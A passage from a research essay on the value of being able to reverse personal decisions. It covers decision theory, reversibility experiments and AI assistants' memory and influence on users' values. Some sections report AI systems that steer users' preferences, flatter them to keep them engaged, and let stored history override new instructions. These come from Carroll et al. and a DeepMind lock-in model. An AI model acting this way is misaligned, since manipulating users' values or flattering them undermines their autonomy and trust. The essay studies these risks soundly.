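Here $u_i(o)$ is how much her self at time $i$ values outcome $o$, and $w_i$ is the weight she gives that self. Suppose she gives her past selves no weight and now rates staying at 7 and going at 5. Whichever she chooses, she will come to rate that option at 9. If she weights her present and future selves equally, staying scores 8 and going scores 7. The gap shrinks as she gives her future self more weight, and the options tie if she gives it all the weight.

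In this example, each choice produces a person who is glad she made it. Her later contentment is therefore poor evidence that she chose well or that she was free to choose again. Protecting her ability to change her mind may not help her much, because a woman who has come to love her work in the new city could have every practical means of going back and no wish to do so. If the values she holds now should count, they need to be considered before they change.

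### What people learn only by committing

That is a good argument for waiting only if waiting teaches her what she needs to know. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that sometimes it doesn't. Botanists can study the medicinal uses of rainforest plants while the forest stands, so a government that delays clearing it can learn from their work. But an oil company may have to drill off the California coast to find out whether there is oil there. When people can learn about a project only by starting it, the case for starting is stronger.

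Marriages and vocations are often more like the oil than the plants. A woman who asks herself every month whether to leave her partner may put off buying a flat with him or learning his parents' language. As long as she puts these off, she can't find out what a settled life with him is like, which is what she needs to know to answer her question.

Being able to go back, though, is different from being able to wait. In the numerical example, if the woman can discover what the job is worth only by doing it, waiting gains her nothing, so she stays and gets 6. If she can try the job and return, she averages 8 again, minus whatever she loses by trying it. So when people learn by committing, they have less reason to postpone a decision but just as much reason to want a way back. Fisher and Hanemann add that it also matters how much of a project someone must carry out to learn from it. A three-month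 secondment might tell her enough about the job, but there is no similar trial for having a child.

One person's freedom to change her mind can make another person insecure. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin argues that the power to make binding promises is integral to the ability to have special relationships in a morally good way. If the woman's partner gives up his own work to follow her, he needs some assurance that she won't reopen the question next spring, and she can only give it by giving up some of her freedom to do so.

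Philosophers disagree about whether a good life needs commitments of this kind. According to Chang, Nancy Schauber has argued that promise-like commitments are not necessary for integrity, and Cheshire Calhoun has argued that they are not necessary for a life lived well. Chang is inclined to agree with both. She suspects that the commitments she describes, which a person can withdraw at will, are more central to integrity and a good life, but she doesn't argue for this. Valuing such commitments is no reason to make them harder to leave. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Gary Chartier defines commitment more strictly, as a decision that the person treats as one she may not simply alter at will. Even that falls well short of lock-in, because she could still alter the decision if she had a new reason to.

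Calhoun's later work gives some support to the other side. Tiberius (2018), reviewing Calhoun's *Doing Valuable Time*, explains that for Calhoun a meaningful life is one spent on ends that the person, in their own best judgement, has reason to value for their own sake. That judgement can change. If a lawyer stops believing in the law at 45 and can't leave the profession, her later years will be less meaningful on this account, however faithfully she works.

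### Liking what one can't exchange

Being able to change a decision may make people less satisfied with it, even if they never do change it. In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) taught Harvard students to print photographs and then had each of them give up one of their two prints. Over the next few days, students whose choice was final came to prefer the print they had kept more strongly than did students who could still swap. Only one student asked to swap. The difference was much the same about a week after the deadline, so the effect seems to have lasted after students could no longer swap. However, that later result was only marginally significant and came from 25 people.

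These students knew before choosing whether the choice was final, so those with one chance may just have chosen more carefully. Gilbert and Ebert therefore ran a second experiment in which students learned this only after choosing. Students ranked nine art posters and picked either their third or their fourth favourite to take home. Fifteen minutes later, the 14 whose choice was final ranked their poster about 0.7 of a place higher on average, while the 15 who could exchange theirs at any time in the next month ranked it no higher than before. Both groups ranked the posters, chose one and ranked them again, so the artefact Chen and Risen identified should have affected them equally.

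People don't foresee this effect. Other students predicted that being able to exchange a print or poster would make no difference to how much they liked it. When Gilbert and Ebert described both versions of the poster experiment to 89 more students, 66% said they would rather take part in the one that allowed exchanges. So a person's wish to keep her options open is weak evidence that doing so will make her happier.

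Later experiments mostly agree. In their review *Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility: An Empirical Overview* (2016), Bullens and van Harreveld say earlier research has unequivocally shown that people are less satisfied with reversible decisions and regret them more. Experiments from the same group suggest why. In *Keeping one's options open*, reversible decisions stayed on people's minds and reduced their working memory, the capacity to hold and use information while doing something else. In *Reversible decisions* (2013), people who had made a final choice more readily thought of the merits of their chosen option and the faults of the rejected one. People who could still reverse their choice tended to think of the chosen option's faults and the rejected option's merits instead.

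Li, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Decision Reversibility and Satisfaction*, found a much larger effect among 130 students of human resource management in Shanghai, who chose one of three real applicants for a job at an invented company. Satisfaction rose among students whose choice was final and fell among the 64 who could still change it, though only three of them did so. The study's design may partly explain the size of the effect. One of the two satisfaction questions asked how confident students were that the candidate was competent, and students who saw their decision as preliminary might reasonably have reported less confidence. Before the last rating, the researchers also asked everyone how often they thought another choice would have been better, which could have raised doubts in students who could still act on them.

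Reversibility doesn't always lower satisfaction, so "unequivocally" is too strong. The Association for Psychological Science's *When Decisions Satisfy, and When They Upset* describes a poster experiment by Shiner. Satisficers, who settle for a good enough option, were happier when the choice was final, while maximizers, who look for the best one, were happier when they could change it. In *Reversibility*, Ang, Liu and Davvetas (2020) asked whether reversibility lowers satisfaction in every kind of decision, and reported that it does in decisions based on quality.

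The cost can be added to the example of the job. Suppose that whatever the woman ends up with is worth 10% less to her because she was able to change her mind. Staying without a second thought is still worth 6, while keeping both options open is now worth 7.2 instead of 8. She should keep them open unless the loss is above 25%. But the answer depends on how likely the job is to be the better option. If that chance is $p$ and the loss is a fraction $k$, she gains by keeping both open when

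$$(1-k)(6+4p) > 6$$

With $k$ at 10%, this holds only if $p$ is above one in six. Someone who is already 90% sure she should stay would do better to stop thinking about it.

No experiment has measured $k$ for jobs or marriages, and Gilbert and Ebert doubt that their result applies to every decision of that kind. A job can have many more hidden defects than a poster, and they write that someone who had to choose a home, a job or a spouse with little information might well be more satisfied in the end if she could choose again.

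### Decisions that are better closed

Someone who favours protection can reply that letting people reverse a decision is different from encouraging them to. Employees may resign at any time, yet most stay in their jobs. This answers the worry that protection would make people fickle, since very few participants in these experiments changed their choice. It is a weaker reply to Gilbert and Ebert, whose student participants liked their prints less simply because they knew they could swap them.

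Some resolutions seem better locked. Suppose a man used to enjoy humiliating his younger colleagues and has resolved to stop. It's hard to think of anything he could learn that would make it right to start again, so the option has no value to him and could even harm him. Option value is calculated as if the person will know more later but have the same aims, and aims can get worse. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman in the nineteenth century who intends to give his land to the peasants when he inherits it, but fears that his ideals will fade. Because he sees his ability to change his mind as the danger, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke, and he asks her to refuse even if he later begs her to agree.

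People with bad resolutions can be just as certain. A father who has cut off his son for marrying outside the faith may think of reconciliation much as the reformed bully thinks of cruelty. Neither can settle the matter by how sure he feels, but each can rule out an action and remain willing to discuss it. The bully can refuse ever to humiliate anyone again and still listen when a colleague tells him that his jokes are cruel. His resolution would then be like one of Nozick's revisable precedents, with a very high standard for revising it.

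Protecting a person's freedom to change her values also doesn't help with an act that she can't undo. The people who regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted needed a delay before sending. European Union law instead lets buyers reverse most online purchases within 14 days, which is long enough for most coherence shifts to fade. Because this right expires, buyers can then settle into their decision, although the photography students' lingering doubts suggest that they may not do so straight away.

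Waiting can also be irreversible. The OECD gives the example of climate policy. A government that postpones action keeps its money, but warming continues and some of the damage may be permanent. Similarly, telling a woman of 39 to take her time deciding whether to have children doesn't protect both of her options, because she may lose the ability to have them while she waits.

### When someone else reopens the question

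A law that lets people withdraw from a contract leaves them to decide whether to use it. Friends, parents and advisers can go further and ask someone to reconsider. Suppose the woman has narrowly decided to stay, and a friend who thinks she should have gone asks her about it once a month. Because verdicts on close cases waver, there is a 5% chance each time that she says yes to going. If she hands in her notice the first time she says yes, the chance that she will have left within a year is $1-0.95^{12}$, or 46%. The friend can produce this result without offering any argument, provided he keeps asking while she stays and stops once she leaves.

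Reminding a person that she could still leave may also influence whether she does. If reversible choices bring the faults of the chosen option to mind, as they tended to in *Reversible decisions*, repeated reminders push her toward leaving. They can hurt her even if she stays. *The impact of doubt on the experience of regret*, by van de Calseyde, Zeelenberg and Evers, found that doubts arising after a decision made regret more intense, because people blamed themselves more for choosing badly. The paper covers six sets of studies and two pilots, with 2,268 participants in all.

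A rule that others should wait until she asks works badly if she doesn't know that she has a reason to reconsider. If she turned the job down because she believed the company was about to fail, and her friend learns that this was false, he should tell her. Telling her once lets her weigh the fact for herself, while asking every month whether she is really happy gives her no new information.

People's own preferences can also affect which of someone else's decisions they try to reopen. Parents who dislike their daughter's fiancé may keep urging her to think carefully about the wedding but never question the law degree they wanted for her. A fair test is whether they would raise the question just as often if she had decided the other way. Few parents would pass it, and an adviser who says he only wants to keep her options open should meet the same standard.

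### When the case for protection is strong

The case for protecting the ability to change one's mind is strongest for a person whose values on the matter are still unsettled. She is most likely to find that the other option was better, so $p$ is high, and she has few commitments that others rely on. For example, a 19-year-old choosing between her family's business and a degree has much more to learn about her options than a woman of 50 who has twice turned down promotion and been glad both times.

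Higher stakes don't by themselves strengthen the case for keeping a choice open. If every value in the job example were ten times larger, the option to change her mind would be worth ten times as much, but a 10% loss of satisfaction would also be ten times larger, so the comparison would come out the same. Higher stakes do strengthen the case when the cost of keeping the option is roughly fixed, like a month's rent on a flat in her old city. They also matter because large decisions are more often hard to undo, and she may not be able to bear the loss from a mistake even if the gamble is good on average.

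Outside influence is a separate reason to protect the ability to change one's mind. If the woman resolved the conflict because somebody flattered her, hid a fact or wore her down, reopening it can correct what she herself would consider an error. The usual arguments against reopening it are also weaker in this case. Her promises to her partner may still bind her, but someone else partly determined how much weight she gave her career, and being content with the result does not make it her own.

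The case for protecting a person's ability to change her mind is weak when she could learn nothing more, when she can learn only by committing herself, or when other people have planned their lives around her promise. It is also weak for small choices where she can live with either option, because doubt may harm her more than a mistake would. Protection adds little when her values would drift back on their own, as most people's did in the panel studies.

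## What AI systems could do when a user's values are unsettled

An AI assistant could take the place of the friend who asks the woman every month whether she should have gone. The company that makes the assistant decides how it behaves with millions of users, so its choices affect far more people than one friend's habits do. The two companies whose models appear most often in this research have published how they want those models to behave.

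### What the developers' rules cover

Anthropic trains Claude to follow a document called *Claude's constitution*, which applies to its general-access models, though some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to offer balanced perspectives, be wary of promoting its own views, and encourage people to think independently instead of relying on it. In its study of personal guidance, Anthropic says it has also begun to monitor whether Claude's advice is honest and preserves the user's autonomy, both of which it considers harder to pin down than sycophancy.

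Anthropic mostly prefers judgement to fixed rules. In *Claude's new constitution*, its post introducing the constitution, it explains that rules make a model more predictable and easier to test, but that a model can apply them badly in situations nobody foresaw. An assistant needs judgement to notice that a user is torn, but a fixed rule could require it to delete its guesses about the user's priorities after a year, and anyone could check whether it did.

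OpenAI reorganised its equivalent, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's values as well as their instructions, and stay faithful to what people intend. Human agency is now one of the Spec's five core values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI also doesn't want a model to adopt a perspective just because it thinks the user would like to hear it. The company acknowledges that its models do not yet fully behave as the Spec describes.

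The passage in OpenAI's Model Spec closest to value conflicts covers what a model should do when it predicts that someone will regret a choice. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes it in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. The model may point out that the harder option could serve the user's deeper commitments better, and help the user reflect. But it must not treat its prediction of what the user might eventually decide as "a decision the ...". So if the model predicts that the woman will regret leaving her partner, it can tell her so once, and then it should help her write the acceptance letter. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance for difficult cases.

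OpenAI's earlier post *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one that models should pursue on their own initiative. Applied to the last section's argument about keeping options open, the same reasoning implies that a model should not quietly steer people away from commitments because its developers believe open options are good for them.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules for young people are mainly about protecting them from harm and have little to do with unsettled values. Anthropic restricts its consumer app to adults and asks Claude to adjust if there are signs that it is talking to a minor. OpenAI admits teenagers, and in December 2025 it added principles for 13- to 17-year-olds that put their safety ahead of other goals and direct them towards support from people they know. A 17-year-old deciding whether to join the family business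 is in no danger, but talking it over with a chatbot may be the most formative conversation she ever has with one.

The guidance on high-stakes decisions has a similar gap. In legal, medical and financial matters, Anthropic wants Claude to acknowledge its limits and recommend a human professional. That makes sense for a question about a medicine dose, which an expert can answer better than the user, but no professional has that kind of authority over whether the woman should put her career before her partner.

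None of these principles sets a period after which a model should stop treating a stated priority as current, or gives a procedure for when someone comes back to an old decision with doubts. The closest guidance is a new part of the Model Spec about memory. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, explains that a model should weigh the usefulness of stored context against the risk that it is out of date. A one-time request should not become a lasting preference unless the user says so. The model should also distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, and inferred preferences must never override explicit instructions. A model that followed these rules would avoid much of the trouble Yang found, where stored history overrode a new instruction.

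### The job offer, with an assistant

An example makes more specific measures easier to assess. Suppose the woman writes late one evening that she has the offer, that her partner won't even discuss moving, and that she should obviously take it. Before agreeing or disagreeing, the assistant asks what she would gain and lose by going. She replies that she has worked towards a post like this for ten years, and that her partner has had a bad year and his family lives nearby.

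She is about to rule out staying, so the assistant makes the best case for it, which is that other senior posts may come up closer to home and he may have reasons she hasn't heard. When she asks what it thinks, it says it leans slightly towards the job because of the ten years, but that this would change if his family depends on him. She thinks it over for two days and accepts. The assistant drafts the letter without raising the matter again.

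The assistant writes in its memory that she accepted this offer in March, mainly because of the years she had put in, and that his reasons were unclear. It does not write that she puts her career first. The note expires after a year unless she renews it, and she can edit or delete it before then. When an offer comes from another city three years later, the assistant asks what matters to her now. She can bring up the earlier decision, but the assistant doesn't use it as evidence of the kind of person she is.

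### How good the evidence is for each measure

Researchers have not tested any of these measures by following people from one real conflict to the next. The evidence for the measures comes from experiments on related questions, and it is stronger for some than for others.

An assistant that first asks how the user weighs the two sides should be less likely to tip a close choice by accident. In the framing experiments, the side people encountered first influenced what they read for the next three weeks. In the American experiment with a neutral thinking partner, even a chatbot that recommended nothing shifted people's priorities. But someone who has stated a verdict may later remember and repeat it, which is one possible reason the holiday ratings lasted three years. It is therefore safer to ask the user what matters on each side than which way she is leaning.

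The best support for setting out the case for the option being dropped comes from the same framing experiment, in which people who saw both frames at the start went on to read about equally from each side. Business graduates for years kept their low opinion of the employers they had turned down, probably because nothing ever tested it. A good case for the rejected option might prevent that, but it might also set off a coherence shift, as presenting the considerations as conflicting did in the coal-mine study. After the decision, thinking about the merits of the rejected option seems to make people less content. The assistant should therefore make this case only once, before the user decides.

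An AI system would be wrong to give some users the strongest argument for the other option at all. A woman who writes that she is leaving a partner who hits her, for example, does not need the strongest argument for staying.

Giving a view when asked carries the most obvious risk of influence, but refusing has downsides too. Anthropic found people who told Claude they were using AI because they couldn't get or afford a professional. It also cites a UK AI Security Institute study in which people were very likely to adopt an AI system's guidance, even when the stakes were high. If the assistant explains its view, the user can check the reason later, which matters because people in the persuasion experiments could hardly tell false claims from true ones. A user who remembers only that the assistant favoured the job can't tell whether that advice still holds when his mother falls ill, unless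 he also remembers that it assumed his family didn't need him.

However, the reason the model gives has to be one its advice depended on. If the model reaches an answer first and then produces a plausible justification, she would be checking the wrong thing.

The assistant can record the woman's decision as provisional without telling her that it is. Harvard students liked their photographs less when they knew they could still exchange them, and repeated reminders that nothing is final could make her like her new job less too. The label is for the assistant's memory, where it keeps the assistant from treating one decision as a standing preference. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) explain that a bare record of choices leaves out the reasons for them. When someone puts career ahead of relationships, the choice looks the same whether it came from ambition or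 from social pressure. They argue for representing the reasons behind people's values, so that a system can tell a change the person would endorse on reflection from drift under outside pressure. They concede that this approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

Unlike editing, expiry works even if the user doesn't notice that the record is wrong. In the job experiments, people whose preferences had shifted believed they had held the new ones all along, which suggests that many users would read an outdated or mistaken profile and see nothing to correct. Expiry makes sense only for the assistant's record of how the user trades one value against another, since it would be a nuisance if her allergies and address were deleted too. Personal rules should also be exempt. If she has asked the assistant to hold her to leaving work by six, letting that rule lapse without warning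 would defeat its purpose.

The last measure, not citing a past choice as proof of character, follows from Bem's theory that people infer their values partly from what they have done. If an assistant tells her she has always put people first, it makes that inference for her, perhaps wrongly. Yang's experiment with the investment letter includes a partial test. Slightly fewer people sent the cancellation letter when the assistant questioned them by citing their own earlier reason than when it cited none, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Still, the measure has almost no downside, which is a fair reason to adopt it on thin evidence.

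In that experiment, the assistant's questions also stopped many people from sending the letter they had asked for. Such questions may prevent a message the user would regret, but they are an imposition on someone who made up her mind last week and wants a letter. She may well switch to an assistant that asks fewer questions. One reasonable compromise is to ask once, and to skip the question if she says she has decided, unless the act is both sudden and hard to undo.

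Even with all six measures in place, the assistant would not be neutral, because it still has to mention one consideration before another. A model that always mentions achievement first will push many people in the same direction. Varying the order at random between users would cancel this push on average, but each user would still be influenced by the order she happened to get.

### Models of an assistant that learns from the past

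Mathematical work also supports the argument for expiry. In 2024 Micah Carroll and colleagues at Berkeley modelled AI systems that serve people whose preferences change and can be influenced. They showed that the usual training methods, which treat preferences as fixed, can reward a system for changing what people want. They also compared eight ways of defining the system's goal to allow for changing preferences. Each one either permitted unwanted influence or made the system too cautious.

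Their work dealt with one person at a time. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a paper from Google DeepMind, modelled populations in which everybody has a personal assistant. Leaving out the influence of other people and random variation, the core of the model is two equations:

$$V_{t+1} = V_t + \alpha\,(M_t - V_t) + w\,(E_t - V_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = M_t + \lambda\,(V_t - M_t)$$

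$V$ stands for the user's values, $M$ for the assistant's picture of them, and $E$ for the values that would best suit her present circumstances. In each step, her own experience moves her values a fraction $w$, the learning weight, of the way to $E$. How strongly the assistant pulls her values towards $M$ is measured by $\alpha$, which the paper calls alignment strength. The assistant updates $M$ towards her current values at a rate $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.1$, it closes a tenth of the gap in each step.

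The trouble is that $M$ is always somewhat out of date, so the assistant pulls her towards her past. If her circumstances change at a steady rate, she ends up trailing behind them by a fixed number of steps. Rearranging the formula that Tomašev and colleagues derive gives

$$\text{lag} = \frac{1}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

Without an assistant, the lag is $1/w$. With an assistant, the lag grows with the ratio of the assistant's influence to its speed of updating. The table uses the paper's default of 0.05 for $w$. The last column, also calculated from the two equations, covers a single sudden change, such as a bereavement or a first child.

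| Influence $\alpha$ | Updating speed $\lambda$ | Lag behind steady change | Share of a sudden change still to make after 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no assistant) | – | 20 steps | Under 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 steps | 6% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 steps | 37% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 steps | 5% |

Faster updating undoes most, but not all, of the damage from a strong influence. In the full simulations, recovery from a sudden change became much slower when $\alpha$ was above 0.25 and $\lambda$ below 0.1, and raising $\lambda$ greatly reduced this slowdown.

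Tomašev and colleagues call this value lock-in. They describe a strongly influenced population as trapped after a large shock, but their run ended 120 steps later. In the simplified equations, a user who goes through one sudden change always adapts eventually, provided that $w$ and $\lambda$ are above zero. The third row of the table shows someone who is still adapting after 120 steps. That is closer to a long delay than to lock-in, although a delay can last until the decision no longer matters. We can't tell from the model whether the delay would be weeks or decades, because the steps have no fixed length and the researchers chose the parameters instead of estimating them from real users.

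Flattery makes the delay harder to escape. In the model, people use the assistant less when its picture no longer fits them, and the probability of use is

$$P = e^{-\gamma(1-s)\,d^2}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between her values and the assistant's picture of them, $\gamma$ is how much a poor fit puts her off, and $s$ is how sycophantic the assistant is, from 0 to just under 1. With the default $\gamma$ of 5 and a distance of 0.5, she uses an honest assistant 29% of the time. If $s$ is 0.8, she uses it 78% of the time, because sycophancy hides most of the poor fit.

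The paper also considers an assistant that reduces its influence when the user is out of step with her circumstances. This helps only for a while unless the assistant also updates its stored picture of her. Otherwise, once she has adapted and its influence returns to normal, the assistant starts to pull her back toward the old picture. By analogy, an assistant that stayed tactfully quiet during a woman's divorce but kept its notes describing her as happily married would cause trouble a year later.

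More fundamentally, the model has a right answer built in. Falling behind $E$ counts as a loss by definition, and an assistant that adjusted its influence according to the distance from $E$ would need to know what the woman ought to value. OpenAI tells its models not to make that judgement for people. The researchers disclaim any ethical conclusion and note that resisting a change in society's norms can be a moral duty. Speeding up $\lambda$ avoids the problem, because it requires only an up-to-date picture of her values.

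Tomašev and colleagues warn that rapid adjustment could make the system swing back and forth. The panel studies suggest a more ordinary worry. Most changes in adults' answers were fluctuations around a settled view, so an assistant that revised its picture of a user after every conversation would mistake a bad evening for a change in values. Slow updating does little harm to a woman of 50 whose priorities have hardly changed in years, but an assistant's picture of a student should expire much sooner. This is a reason to base the expiry period on how settled a person's views on a matter are, if the assistant could tell.

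### A trial lasting six months

A trial could show which of these measures help. It would recruit adults, mostly under 30, who are undecided about a real conflict between their own values, such as one over a move, a career or the care of a relative. It would exclude anyone in crisis or at risk from a partner. For six months, each participant would have a general-purpose assistant with memory. This is ambitious, but the scale of Velez and colleagues' experiment suggests it could be done.

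Randomly switching each of the six measures on or off for each participant, with equal probability, would take fewer people than testing each measure in a separate group. One person's assistant might first ask how she weighs the considerations but never let its notes expire, while another's might let its notes expire without asking that question first. About half the participants would have any given measure, and everyone would be included in all six comparisons. When the measure on giving views is off, the assistant would lay out the considerations and decline to pick a side.

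After six months, interviewers who don't know which measures a participant received would ask her how she would decide if the same choice came up again, on a scale from 0 to 100. They would then ask how she would answer if the main reason for her choice no longer held and, separately, if something trivial had changed, such as the colour of the new office. If her resolution is reversible, her answer should change a lot for the serious reason and hardly at all for the trivial one. The main result is the difference between these two changes. Large changes in both cases would suggest that the measure had only made her suggestible.

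To check for side effects, the researchers could also ask her how satisfied she is with her choice, since several of the measures might lower her satisfaction. They could then ask how she now ranks the values at stake and compare her answer with what the assistant has stored about her. If expiry works, the stored record should match her current ranking more closely.

About 1,210 people would need to finish the trial for it to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations on any one measure, after allowing for six comparisons. That means recruiting about 2,000 people if 60% finish, or more than 3,600 if only a third do, as in the experiment with the surgeon's case.

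The trial would test reversibility, not path dependence. Testing path dependence would require a randomised push towards one side and several times as many people, as would the proposed experiment with volunteers. Participants would also only be supposing that a reason has gone, which is not the same as losing it. Some will get a real second offer within the six months, and the researchers should record what they do, even though there will be too few of them to support a conclusion.
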